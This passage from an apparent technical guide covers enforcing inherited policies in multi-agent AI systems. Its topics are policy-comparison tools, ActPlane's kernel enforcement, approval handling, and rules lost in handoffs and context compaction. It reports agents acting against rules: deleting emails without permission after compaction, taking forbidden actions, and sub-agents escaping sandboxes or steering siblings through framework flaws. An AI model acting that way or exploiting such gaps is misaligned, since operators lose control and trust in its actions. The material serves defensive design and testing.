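Any request in the set on the left is a counterexample, which an engineer can read to decide whether it matters. Running the test in both directions shows whether *X* is stricter, looser or equivalent, or whether each policy allows something that the other refuses.

To include approvals, give deny the rank 0, ask 1 and allow 2. *X* is then no looser than *Y* if

*X*(*r*) ≤ *Y*(*r*) for every request *r*.

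If both policies return "ask", the software also has to compare who must approve. A policy that accepts any employee's approval is looser than one that requires the fraud team's.

The comparison has to use final decisions, after the enforcement point has resolved any "not applicable" and "indeterminate" results. Otherwise, two policies with identical rules but different defaults would appear equivalent.

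In the example from the section on first-applicable, where an engineer sorted the ordered list by name, the test would return a counterexample such as a $200 refund, which no longer needs approval. If the test compared the original W2 with the narrowed version, it would return a deletion in the scratch folder, which is the change the author intended.

### A strictness test that counts patterns

Microsoft's draft specification of May 2026 includes a test with the same purpose for the settings objects that connect the toolkit to agent frameworks. These objects contain limits such as the maximum number of tool calls, a list of allowed tools and a list of blocked patterns (text that a call's arguments must not contain).

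Under the draft, policy A is stricter than policy B if each of seven numerical settings is at least as strict in A as in B, A has at least as many blocked patterns, and A requires human approval wherever B does. A must also be strictly tighter than B on at least one of these criteria.

Counting the patterns ignores what they block. Suppose the parent blocks the pattern "payroll", the sub-agent blocks "draft" and "temp", and all other settings are the same. The sub-agent's policy counts as stricter because it has two patterns and the parent's has one. But it allows a call to read the payroll ledger, which the parent would block.

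The test also gets the opposite case wrong. If the parent blocks "payroll_2025" and "payroll_2026" and the sub-agent blocks "payroll", the sub-agent blocks everything the parent blocks and more, but it fails the test because it has only one pattern.

Microsoft leaves the list of allowed tools out of the comparison. An empty list allows every tool. If a parent allows only the refund tool and has a limit of ten tool calls, a sub-agent with an empty list and a limit of nine would count as stricter, even though it can use any tool. The comparison also omits the setting that logs all calls, so a policy can turn off logging and still pass.

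A better version would compare contents. The sub-agent's allowed tools should be a subset of the parent's, counting an empty list as every tool. For plain text patterns, each pattern the parent blocks should contain at least one that the sub-agent blocks. For example, if the parent blocks "payroll_2025", the sub-agent can block "payroll" instead, because any text that contains the first also contains the second. Patterns with wildcards or regular expressions need a more powerful method.

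The draft also recommends a function that detects conflicts, but this function only checks for odd settings within one policy. For example, it warns if a policy lists allowed tools but permits no tool calls, or if a time limit is under five seconds. It doesn't compare rules or levels, so it wouldn't find any of the five pairs.

### Tools that search every possible request

Margrave, which Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues introduced in 2005, compares policies written in XACML. It turns a policy into a decision diagram, a branching structure in which each path represents a group of requests and ends in the decision for them. An engineer can use it to check a property, such as "no customer records leave the company", or to find every request on which two versions of a policy give different decisions. The second use suits policies that nobody has described in full, because the engineer only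 has to judge the changes.

Amazon's Zelkova compares two AWS policies by translating them into logical formulas. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to look for a request that the first policy allows and the second denies. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the first policy is no looser than the second. This proof covers all possible requests, which no number of sample tests can do. But the solver may fail to reach an answer, because matching text patterns can be hard for it.

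Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, leaves out features such as loops so that a solver can analyse its policies. A matching prohibition always overrides any permission. Cedar rules can only permit or forbid, so W1 would have to become a permission that requires proof of approval, or the software around Cedar would have to handle approvals.

These tools analyse the rules and the request as described to them. They don't check whether the description is true, so a solver could prove that no customer records leave the company while a mislabelled file of customer records is sent out. Their results also depend on every action reaching the enforcement point.

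### Rules in ordinary language

All these methods need exact rules, but many rules for agents are written in ordinary language. Baracaldo found that many frameworks for natural-language rules handle conflicts by measuring how similar two texts are. This is a poor way to settle conflicts. For example, a request to "share complaint data with our analytics partner" resembles S3 more than O1, so such a system might select S3 and ignore O1, which should take priority.

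Translating the sentences into logic first is more promising. Baracaldo describes one system that turns policy documents into code for checking tool calls. Another uses a language model to translate health insurance rules into Prolog, a logic programming language, and then uses the translated rules to determine whether a claim is valid. But neither system was designed for policies from several authorities, which nested agents have.

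A wrong translation can make the later proof worthless. Suppose a model translates O1 as "deny emails that send customer records to addresses outside the company", which leaves out uploads. A search would then report no conflict between O1 and a rule that allows uploading customer records to the analytics firm's server, even though the original O1 forbids that upload.

The comparison test can help catch such errors. An engineer can have a model translate the same sentence several times, then search for requests on which the versions disagree. If one version blocks uploads and another allows them, O1's author can look at a specific upload and say which is right. The author should also check edge cases, such as a refund of exactly $100 or a contractor with a company email address, because only these checks will reveal a mistake that every version makes.

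A company should measure how often translation makes errors on its own rules before relying on it. It should count translations that are too loose separately from those that are too strict, because loose ones can leak records, while strict ones usually cause complaints.

### Rules and sub-agents that appear during a task

Some agents' policies are written only when the task begins. Conseca, another system in Baracaldo's review, uses a language model to write a policy for each situation, which ordinary software then enforces reliably. Because the model may write a flawed policy, the system should test whether the policy is looser than the parent's before it takes effect. This extends the check that ActPlane makes when a running agent adds a rule.

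Baracaldo advises against using a model to guard itself. For the same reason, a model that writes a rule for someone shouldn't be the only judge of whether the rule means what that person wanted.

When an orchestrator starts a new sub-agent, the system needs to check only the sub-agent's new rules against those it inherits from the chain above. It can do this just before the sub-agent starts, given how quickly the firewall tool handled a similar number of rules. Sub-agents that share a budget or data are an exception, because their combined actions may break a limit that each respects alone.

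The system must also make sure the policy it checked is the one that runs. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a policy engine stores a cryptographic hash of each agent's definition at registration. A hash is a short code that changes if the definition changes. The engine recomputes the hash at the start of each task, and a mismatch means someone, or the agent itself, has altered the definition. If the hash also covered the inherited rules, a change at any level would trigger a new search for conflicts.

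### Conditions that depend on earlier actions

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that many important violations arise from a sequence of actions, such as reading a database and then sending an email. Only three of its eight example policies can be evaluated before a task starts. They check the agent's definition, documentation and permitted hours. The other five depend on what happens during the task.

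Conflict detection can still find some of these conflicts in advance. According to the same paper, most policies need only a few values from the history, such as the most sensitive data accessed so far, whether a person has approved anything, and the number of steps taken. A search can treat these values as extra fields in the request. It could then find that one rule allows an email after approval while another forbids it once the agent has read customer records.

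Some combinations of these values may never occur in practice. For example, the search may report a conflict that arises only if the sub-agent has read payroll, which S4 prevents. In *A Formal Framework for Policy Analysis*, Craven, Lobo and colleagues connect a formal description of the policies to a description of how the system's behaviour changes over time. The software can then discard conflicts that no sequence of actions can reach. The result depends on how accurate the description of behaviour is, and a language model's choice of actions is hard to predict.

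The values also have to include what other agents have done. In one of the paper's examples, an advisory agent at a financial institution reads confidential information about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. The trading agent's reply may combine information that the firm must keep separate, although neither agent has broken a rule on its own. A search that covers one agent at a time would miss this. The paper doesn't settle what a sub-agent's history should add to its parent's, but it suggests giving the parent at least the highest sensitivity level and any information barriers involved.

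### Many small scores

Conflicts are hardest to find when policies return scores. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, each policy *j* gives a probability *π*ⱼ that an action violates it. The engine combines them into

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂)…(1 − *π*ₙ).

If 20 policies each return 0.05, *v* is about 0.64. A company that blocks actions when *v* is above 0.5 would block this one, although a violation is very unlikely under each policy alone. No two policies conflict, so there is no conflicting pair to report.

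Copied rules are also a problem here because they inflate *v*. If the organisation and the workflow have the same policy and each copy returns 0.3, *v* rises from 0.3 to 0.51, whereas under deny-overrides a second copy of a prohibition changes nothing. The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the policies' risks are independent, and the risks from two copies of one policy are not. Each policy should therefore appear only once when the engine combines the scores.

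The paper's reference system also treats its scores as measures of severity, because there isn't enough data to convert them into probabilities. A threshold of 0.5 therefore has no clear meaning, and the company has to choose the threshold by trial and error.

The paper recommends starting each new policy in a mode that records scores but blocks nothing, then testing it on a representative sample of past tasks. The test can show that a policy would block too much when combined with the others. A solver can sometimes prove that a policy is safe, but this test can't, because it finds only problems that occur in the sample.

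### Whether tools for large policy sets exist

In March 2026, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* stated that the tools needed to detect and manage interactions in large policy sets did not yet exist. Two of its three authors work for Kyvvu, which sells a policy engine, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but they also know the problem from practice.

The statement is too strong for rules that simply allow or deny under exact conditions. Firewall researchers had working tools two decades earlier, solvers can now compare such policies across every possible request, and Microsoft's agt-policies package accounts for overlapping conditions.

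Baracaldo's review of the field, published in September, found that existing tools still fell short for the mix of rules that agents actually have. Each tool handled only a few kinds of policy, no single place showed all the policies, and resolving conflicts between them remained an open issue. A company can search its exact rules for conflicts today, but it still has to test scores on past tasks, have rule authors check translated sentences, and keep a list of the rules that no tool has compared.

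## Enforcing and testing inherited rules while agents run

A policy can still fail once the agents start work, even if every search for conflicts found none. An enforcement point checks only the actions that pass through it, using the rules and approvals it has at that moment. The refund sub-agent might delete a ledger through a script that no enforcement point checks. The organisation might lower its refund limit while a running sub-agent keeps using the old one. A person might approve one refund for the orchestrator, and the sub-agent might reuse that approval for another.

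### At the tool call, at a gateway or in the operating system

Most agent products check rules at the tool call, after the model requests an action and before the harness carries it out. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that returns "allow", "prompt" or "deny" based on the tool, its arguments, the current state and the policy. A check at this point can take into account, for example, the amount of a refund and which agent requested it. But it doesn't cover what a script does after the call starts it, so Agentao adds a sandbox underneath for shell commands and files.

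The order of the checks can also let a call skip one of them. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude Code, lets a developer write a function that approves or refuses tool calls. This function is the last of six steps, and Anthropic warns that calls approved at an earlier step skip it silently. If the company wrote O2 into this function and a developer later added the refund tool to the list of allowed tools, refunds of any size would go through. A script that runs before every tool call doesn't have this gap, because it comes first and can refuse a call in any mode.

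A gateway sits between the agents and outside services. In *Airlock* (2026), a system for limiting the damage a compromised agent can do, agents never hold credentials for devices and send every outside action through a local service that checks permissions and keeps a journal. A gateway like this can detect a refund whether it came from a tool call or a script. However, the sub-agent can bypass it if it has its own key to the payment service, and the gateway doesn't detect files deleted on the agent's own machine.

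The operating system can monitor every file, process and network connection, including those of a script within a script, but it has little information about what they mean. It can detect a connection to the payment service, but not whether a refund is for $40 or $4,000.

The nine rules therefore belong in different places:

| Rules | Where to enforce them | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| O2, W1, S1: refunds | Gateway to the payment service | It can read the amount from the call |
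| W2, S2: deleting files | Operating system | Every local deletion passes through it |
| W3, S4: reading ledgers | Operating system for files, gateway for a database | Each sees every read of its kind |
| O1, S3: customer records | Both | The gateway sees the recipient, and the operating system can track where the data came from |

A check at the tool call is still useful in front of these, because it can refer the call to a person or block it before any work starts.

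None of the three places automatically connects one agent's actions with another's. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), tracks which earlier events each action depends on, including events from other agents. If the orchestrator reads customer records and gives the sub-agent a summary, a rule in FORGE could block the sub-agent from emailing that summary.

### ActPlane: inherited rules in the kernel

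*ActPlane* enforces rules with eBPF, which runs small checking programs inside the Linux kernel. The paper begins with a study of the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software repositories. Of the 2,116 statements in these files, 64% were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set a condition on an action. The rest described the project.

Software could observe compliance with 83% of these policies, but 74% of the observable ones lacked a detail needed to enforce them. For 64%, the missing detail was about the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". For another 9%, it was about the current task, such as whether the user had approved a change. Whoever writes a high-level rule often doesn't know these details, but the agent doing the work can find them. ActPlane therefore lets agents write concrete rules for themselves and their sub-agents.

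Each process tree, meaning a program and everything it starts, runs in a policy domain. The policy of domain *D* is

policy(*D*) = policy(parent(*D*)) + local(*D*).

A privileged program loads the highest-level rules before the agent starts, and the agent can't change them. The agent can submit new rules later, but the kernel's checker accepts them only if they leave everything inherited unchanged. If an inherited rule blocks an action unless some condition holds, the checker also stops the agent from creating a label that would make the condition appear true.

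A rule can block an operation before it happens, kill the process afterwards, or let the operation proceed and notify the agent. W2 should block the operation, because the ledger may be gone by the time the system kills the process.

Labels let a rule depend on earlier events. A process that reads a secrets file gets a label, which spreads to the files it writes and the processes it starts. A rule can then stop any process with that label from connecting to the internet. O1 could use a label for customer records in the same way. Labels build up over time, and *ActPlane* suggests starting a fresh subprocess to clear them, but it also states that agents can't remove inherited safety labels. A company should therefore test whether a fresh subprocess loses the label that O1 needs.

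### What the 190 traces showed

The main test used 38 rules from 15 of the repositories. For each rule, a coding agent produced five traces, or records of an agent at work. Two obeyed the rule and three broke it: one through a direct tool call, one inside a script, and one behind a harmless-looking command. Another agent then continued from each trace for up to five steps under each enforcement system. A language model judged the outcomes. An outcome was correct if the agent learned of a violation and tried to comply, or if permitted work continued without interference.

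| System | Correct outcomes | Violations resolved, of 114 | Permitted work wrongly disturbed, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that screens each call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns matched against each call | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

All the systems performed about equally well on direct violations. The first three fell to nearly zero on hidden violations because they never detected the forbidden action. ActPlane scored 77.4% in a second test with a different model.

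ActPlane missed 28 violations, often because a model had translated the original instruction into a rule that was too narrow. After the model revised its rules once using evidence from the failures, ActPlane handled 26 of the 28. This result is encouraging for a company that tests and repairs its rules, but the second run used the same traces, so it doesn't measure performance on new violations.

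The slowdown was 1.9% for agent work with 32 active rules, and at most 8.4% when compiling the Linux kernel with 100 active rules. No rule fired during these measurements, so they exclude the time needed to handle a violation.

ActPlane can enforce only 45% of the policies in the study. Most of the rest concern what a file contains or how the agent writes and reasons. A rule that names `git` also misses a custom program that does the same job, although the program's file writes and connections remain visible. In a separate test of 361 workplace tasks, ActPlane stopped 78 of the 106 that ended unsafely without it. The other 28 involved harmful messages, unsafe file contents, or changes inside a service such as a database. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

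Only rules loaded before the agent starts remain effective if the agent is compromised. Rules that the agent writes for itself help an uncompromised agent avoid mistakes, but an attacker who controls the agent could write weak ones.

### Telling an agent why

When ActPlane blocks a commit, it can tell the agent that the tests haven't run and give the command to run them. Detected violations ended in compliance 97.7% of the time with such explanations and 31.4% of the time without them. The two versions detected almost the same number of violations, 88 and 86 of the 114, so the difference came from what happened after detection.

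The scoring exaggerates the benefit if the company only cares about stopping the action. Under the judge's instructions, a violation counted as resolved only if the agent became aware of it, so a silent block could count as a failure even when it prevented the harm. Also, 66% of the clauses across the full set of translated policies only notify the agent, and a notification without its text does nothing.

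ActPlane also wrongly disturbed permitted work more often with explanations (18 times) than without them (once). Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 errors. An agent given a clear reason is likely to follow a mistaken rule as readily as a correct one.

Deny-overrides and intersection produce more refusals than looser algorithms, so they depend more on good explanations. If W2 blocks a deletion, the message should include the rule's name, the sub-agent's permission to delete files in its own scratch folder, and who can grant an exception. But a cooperative agent may abandon legitimate work without objecting, leaving one refusal and no further attempts in the log. The company should review a sample of refusals that agents accepted, as well as those they triggered repeatedly.

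Claude Code already shows Claude the reason when a checking script blocks a call. The parent agent needs the reason too, because if S4 stops the sub-agent from reading payroll, the orchestrator still has permission under W3 and could read the ledger for the sub-agent. Anthropic recently addressed a similar problem in Claude Code. When a model's built-in safeguards stop a sub-agent, Claude Code now tells the parent to narrow the request or inform the user instead of doing the blocked work itself.

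### Rules that change after a sub-agent starts

Rules can change often during a task. In another test of ActPlane, on 21 coding tasks, the agent in charge of the rules submitted 110 changes. A new rule reached the kernel in about 26 millionths of a second.

Other systems apply some changes only to new sub-agents. Anthropic explains that if someone edits a sub-agent's file in Claude Code, the next delegation uses the new version. Some changes, such as adding the first file to a new folder, need a restart. An administrator who removes a tool from the refund sub-agent's file should therefore also stop any copy that is already running. Cai and colleagues found that inherited memory can go stale in the same way.

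Checking once at the start of an action can also leave a gap. *Metis* (2026), a system that controls how agents use tools, checks which application is at the front of the screen before the agent clicks or types. It stores the answer for 250 milliseconds by default, so an agent could type into a different window from the one the system checked. *Airlock* avoids this gap for certain registered actions by checking them again just before they take effect. The final check holds a lock that an order to contain the agent also needs, so the order can't take effect between the check and the action.

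Inherited rules may fail to load. In November 2026, Anthropic added a notice to its desktop app for sessions in which an organisation's remotely managed settings haven't loaded. A notice is enough when someone is watching, but an unattended agent should stop. A stricter change that month applies to Claude Code's remote-control service. If an administrator gives the service a settings file and the file later changes, the service starts no new sessions until someone restarts it.

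### Approvals that outlive their purpose

A child sub-agent in *Metis* inherits its parent's rules but not its record of earlier decisions. The Python version of OpenAI's Codex described in *From Translation to Superset* (2026) also gives every child its own approval context, so a child can't use an approval meant for its parent. But clearing refusals too would let the child ask again for something a person had just refused, so a system should clear approvals and keep refusals. Anthropic's Claude Code now follows a similar principle when a cloud session moves to another machine. It drops the session's allow rules if any of the deny or ask rules can't move too.

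An approval can also become outdated while an agent waits. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a call that needs approval pauses the run, even when a deeply nested agent makes the call. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that an application can store the paused run and resume it later. Suppose a supervisor approves the $250 refund in the evening and the organisation lowers O2 to $200 overnight. The system should recheck the refund against the current rules before paying it. An approval should cover one agent, one action and one set of details, and should work only once.

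Even a valid approval is weak evidence that somebody considered the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment in which a vendor replaced one approval prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting the classifier, but the testers' decline over a session is a good reason to keep W1's threshold high enough that supervisors see few requests.

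### Checks that never reached the sub-agent

Several agent frameworks have had gaps in enforcement between the first agent and the agents below it. OpenAI documents such a gap in its SDK. Input guardrails, which screen incoming requests, run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final answer. A company that enforced O1 only through these guardrails would leave the agents in the middle unchecked. By default, input guardrails also start alongside the model and its tool calls, so a tool may act before the check finishes. OpenAI recommends placing checks next to the tool that takes the action.

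Claude Code's dynamic workflows use a script to start many sub-agents, which Anthropic's documentation once said always ran in `acceptEdits` mode. In June 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* reported that they instead inherited the session's mode, including `bypassPermissions`. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI vendors, but Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* now supports its account. The page no longer gives a fixed mode and applies the ordinary rules for sub-agents, under which they inherit `bypassPermissions`. A workflow can start up to 1,000 agents in one run, so the documentation error could affect many agents at once.

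OpenClaw had a more serious problem with sandboxes, which limit what a program can access. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026) describes how a sandboxed agent could start a child agent without a sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 and lists versions before 2026.3.1 as affected. A day after the first advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3* (2026) reported that a second way of starting child agents had lacked the same protection. OpenClaw now documents a guard that stops a sandboxed agent from starting an unsandboxed one.

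OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026) describes a third flaw, in which OpenClaw checked some requests from sub-agents against the parent's scope instead of their own, so a sub-agent could steer its siblings. A test must therefore check whose authority the system uses, and the two sandbox flaws show that it must also cover every way of starting a child.

Some checks fail with almost no sign. If a project's sub-agent file contains a checking script and nobody has marked the folder as trusted, Claude Code runs the sub-agent without the script and writes an error only to the debug log. It also ignores a misspelled setting. In November 2026, Anthropic gave developers using the Agent SDK a simple option to block an action when a checking function crashes, but they have to turn it on.

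### An acceptance test from the six requests

The company can use its six requests to test whether the rules hold at every depth. The table assumes deny-overrides, the rewritten W2, no S3, and an enforcement point that refuses anything without a clear permission. Agents below the refund sub-agent inherit its rules, and each has its own scratch folder.

| Request | Expected | Change made while the agent runs | Expected after the change | Fact to remove |
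|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refund $250 | Ask | Lower O2's limit to $200 | Deny | The approver's answer |
| B: delete a file in the scratch folder | Allow | Withdraw S2 | Refuse | The file's path |
| C: send customer records to the analytics firm | Deny | Put S3 back | Deny | The label "customer record" |
| D: read the payroll ledger | Deny | Add "allow reading payroll" to a lower agent | Deny | The ledger's name |
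| E: fetch exchange rates | Refuse | Let the workflow allow one site | Allow that site only | The web address |
| F: issue a refund whose amount is missing | Refuse | Replace S1 with "allow refunds" | Refuse | The currency, after filling in an amount of 40 |

The tester should undo each change before the next run. With a fact missing, the system must refuse all six requests. D is the most likely to fail. W3 allows reading every ledger, so if S4 doesn't mark the ledger's name as required, a request with no name matches W3 alone. A tool that treats a blank name as "all ledgers" would then return payroll.

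Each layer needs 18 runs, so three layers need 54. The tester needs separate expected answers for the orchestrator, because S1 to S4 don't bind it. It may not delete scratch files, because no rule gives it permission, but it may read payroll under W3. The tester should therefore also have the refund sub-agent ask the orchestrator for payroll figures, and check that the orchestrator returns none.

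The tester should submit the calls directly in each agent's name, because if a model declines to read payroll, the enforcement point isn't tested. One run of each case is enough when ordinary software makes the decision, but a classifier may decide the same case differently each time, so it needs many runs.

A few additions cover the failures described above:

- Try to delete a test ledger by a direct call, from a script, and from a script that a harmless-looking command starts.
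- Repeat the runs for every way the product can start a sub-agent, and in every mode the company permits.
- Approve one $250 refund, then try to use that approval for a second refund and from a different agent.
- Turn off the enforcement point and confirm that every action stops.
- Slip an obviously wrong refund into a supervisor's normal queue of approvals, with the payment disabled.

### What the log has to contain

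OpenAI advises developers to record both decisions and outcomes. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a system that records which security control an action violated before it ends the session. That is a good start, but nested rules need more detail. A complete entry for request A might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
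| Time and request number | 14:02:11, request 5518 |
| Agent and its chain of parents | Refund sub-agent, started by the billing orchestrator |
| Action, as the enforcement point read it | Refund of $250 on invoice 1187 |
| Place of the check | Gateway to the payment service |
| Policy version | Hash of all nine rules, loaded at 09:00 |
| Every rule's answer, and any missing fact | W1 ask, S1 allow, the rest not applicable; nothing missing |
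| Combined result and final decision | Ask, then allow |
| Approval | The supervisor's name, the time, rule W1 and the text on the screen |
| Message to the agent | "W1 requires a supervisor's approval" |
| Outcome | The payment service's confirmation number |

The enforcement point, not the agent, should write the log entry. It should do so before the action and add the outcome afterwards, so that a crash can't erase the record of the attempt. *Airlock* records certain actions in its journal before it contacts the device.

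The tester then compares the log with independent records, such as the payment service's list of refunds and the files actually on the disk. Any of these results means that the system isn't ready:

- An action goes through, even once, where the table has "deny" or "refuse".
- The system refuses B, or refuses A before a supervisor can answer.
- The decision is right but the reason is wrong, such as "no rule" for F when the amount was missing.
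- A refund or deletion has no log entry.
- An agent still follows an old rule after the longest delay the company accepts.
- The same approval appears beside two payments.

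## When the inherited rules are only instructions in a prompt

The acceptance test has clear expected answers because software decides each request. A payment gateway can read the amount of a refund, but no field in a request shows whether a letter gives medical advice or handles a complaint carelessly. Even ActPlane cannot enforce most of the policies in its study, so a company has to write many of those into a prompt and rely on the model to follow them. When an agent delegates, a rule in a prompt may never reach the sub-agent, or the sub-agent may read it and not follow it.

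### Copied, summarised or left out

*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) describes how a parent agent can keep a task, forward it unchanged, or forward an altered version. A parent agent can handle the rules that come with a task in similar ways.

Copying a rule word for word is the most reliable method, but the copy may refer to things the sub-agent can't see. For example, an agent can't follow "Don't contact this customer again" if it doesn't know which customer the rule concerns.

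More often, the parent summarises the rules. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, instructs its orchestrator to give each sub-agent a self-contained prompt with explicit constraints, scope and limitations. It also asks for a concise prompt, so the orchestrator's model has to decide what to cut.

A rule can also be missing from the sub-agent's prompt, either because the product doesn't pass it down or because the parent agent left it out as unimportant. A missing rule is easy to find by reading the prompt, but a weakened one is harder to spot because the prompt still mentions its subject. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this weakening "constraint drift", in which the rule may still appear in a prompt or summary but no longer governs the action.

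### An invented example with two handoffs

Suppose the company sells heaters, and its refund sub-agent can start another sub-agent to write letters. The invented messages below show how a condition can disappear.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| The organisation's rule, in the orchestrator's prompt | "If a customer reports an injury, don't discuss fault until the legal team has replied. You may apologise for the inconvenience." |
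| The orchestrator's message to the refund sub-agent | "Refund $250 for the heater and write to the customer, who was burned. Apologise, and be careful about fault. Legal has the case." |
| The refund sub-agent's message to the letter writer | "Write a sincere apology to a customer burned by our heater, and confirm the $250 refund." |

The letter writer apologises for the company's faulty heater, which admits fault before the legal team has replied.

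The first handoff turned a condition into advice to be careful. The second dropped the advice but kept the apology, so an exception to the rule became the whole instruction. Neither message contains a false statement. The enforcement log would show an approved $250 refund and nothing unusual.

If the orchestrator had dropped the exception instead, the letter writer might have sent a burned customer a cold note with no apology, which would still be a failure, though a smaller one.

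### How handoffs weaken a rule

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this problem. In its invented office tasks, something has to happen before an agent may act. For example, a security team must approve a summary before anyone sends it to a vendor.

A reviewer model read the full record and correctly identified the missing approval in all 1,296 episodes. A model then wrote a handoff, and an executor chose an action after reading the handoff but not the full policy. The later failures therefore came from the handoff or the executor.

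| How the handoff treated the requirement | Requirement lost its force | Executor chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed it but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Put a plan or deadline before it | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |

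These rates don't show how often ordinary orchestrators weaken a rule, because Sun and colleagues set up each kind of handoff deliberately. They also told the executor to treat caveats as non-blocking, which made forbidden actions more likely once a requirement had become a caveat. Results also varied greatly by model. GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action in the main test, while one configuration of DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in 58.3% of episodes.

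A second test simulated handoffs of different lengths. After one step of light summarising, the requirement had lost its force in 25% of cases, but the executor never chose the forbidden action. After two steps, the requirement had lost its force in every case, and the executor chose the forbidden action in 54.2% of them. That rate was 83.3% after three steps and 79.2% after four. The longer handoffs also changed the format and put more pressure on the agent to deliver, so the number of steps alone may not explain the increase.

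When nothing was added to the handoff, executors chose the forbidden action 81.2% of the time. Adding only the missing condition reduced this to 73.4%, while adding only a statement that the problem blocked the action reduced it to zero. An agent that reads "approval is missing" may treat it as background information, so a handoff also has to state that the agent must not act without approval.

Sun and colleagues also left the damaged handoff unchanged and prompted the executor to check its authorisation. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. But the handoff was still wrong, and any other agent that relied on it without the same prompt would have the same problem.

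### Rules lost inside a single agent

A sub-agent can also lose a rule after receiving it. When an agent's history becomes too long for the model, many harnesses replace it with a summary, a process called compaction. The agent then continues from the summary, which may omit the rule.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into long conversations. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived compaction. Many of the conversations were made by joining unrelated ones, which may have made a single instruction look unimportant.

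By contrast, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of users' instructions in 44 real coding sessions survived the next summary. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often tell from its files what it was building, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

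Repeated summaries make this worse. Salle and colleagues also gave agents a software task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints to be kept. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, so a company should measure how many rules its own model omits.

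*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what agents do after such a loss, using seven models and nine tasks. No model broke a rule while it was visible in full, but after compaction they broke rules in 30% of runs. In one task, where the rule forbade purchases above $100, much like W1, violations rose by 43 percentage points. Across the tasks, violations rose by 50 points for rules specific to an organisation but only 6 for general safety norms, such as not destroying a production database. Models often refuse such actions because of their training, but that training doesn't cover one company's $100 limit.

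Chen also varied which model wrote the summary and which one acted on it. Across the three acting models, violation rates ranged from 7% to 13% when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary and from 33% to 93% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote it. If the same holds for delegation, choosing a careful model for the sub-agent won't make up for a parent agent that leaves rules out.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, removed limits from agents' summaries. When a forbidden action was available, agents took it in 55% of runs across six kinds of work and 62% across ten others. Restoring the limits reduced this to zero. Because the limits were removed on purpose, these figures don't measure how often rules go missing in practice. The results also support removing tools that a sub-agent doesn't need.

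Agents sometimes break a rule even when its text is kept. In another test by Wang and colleagues, an agent was told to suggest emails for deletion but wait for permission before deleting them. It deleted none before compaction, but afterwards it deleted some without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. It still did so in 13 sessions when the next message restated the instruction.

### Where to keep the text

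Chen put the same rule in different places before compaction. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. They rose by 50 points when it was in a user's instruction, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output.

A parent agent's rules often arrive in the task message, while the sub-agent author's rules are in the system prompt. If the harness later summarises the task message, the parent's rules are more likely to be dropped or changed than the author's.

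Chen's remedy stores the rules separately and puts them back after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main test. Wang and colleagues similarly used software to extract the user's constraints and append them to each summary. More than 90% of the constraints survived, and models followed them in 93.4–96.3% of test questions. Both methods should also work for handoffs, since the software can attach the same list to each new sub-agent's prompt.

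### Ranking instructions by source

If two instructions conflict, the model has to choose between them. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives priority to the more trusted source. The usual order is the system message first, then the user's messages, then tool output.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to Wallace and colleagues, who in 2024 created training data that taught models to prioritise the more privileged instruction. Later researchers changed model architectures, trained models to reason about the hierarchy, or used automatic checkers during training. In 2026, Guo and colleagues released a large training set for frontier models.

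Ranking rules by source resembles first-applicable with the parent's rules first. If all nine rules were prompt text and higher levels ranked higher, the model's decisions on A, B and C should match the results of that ordering.

D depends on how the workflow's author words W3. An agent can obey both "You may read every ledger" and "don't read payroll" by leaving payroll alone. But if the author writes "read every ledger and check the totals", the agent can't obey both instructions. The higher-ranked one takes precedence, and the sub-agent reads payroll. Under deny-overrides, S4 would block that read however the author had worded W3.

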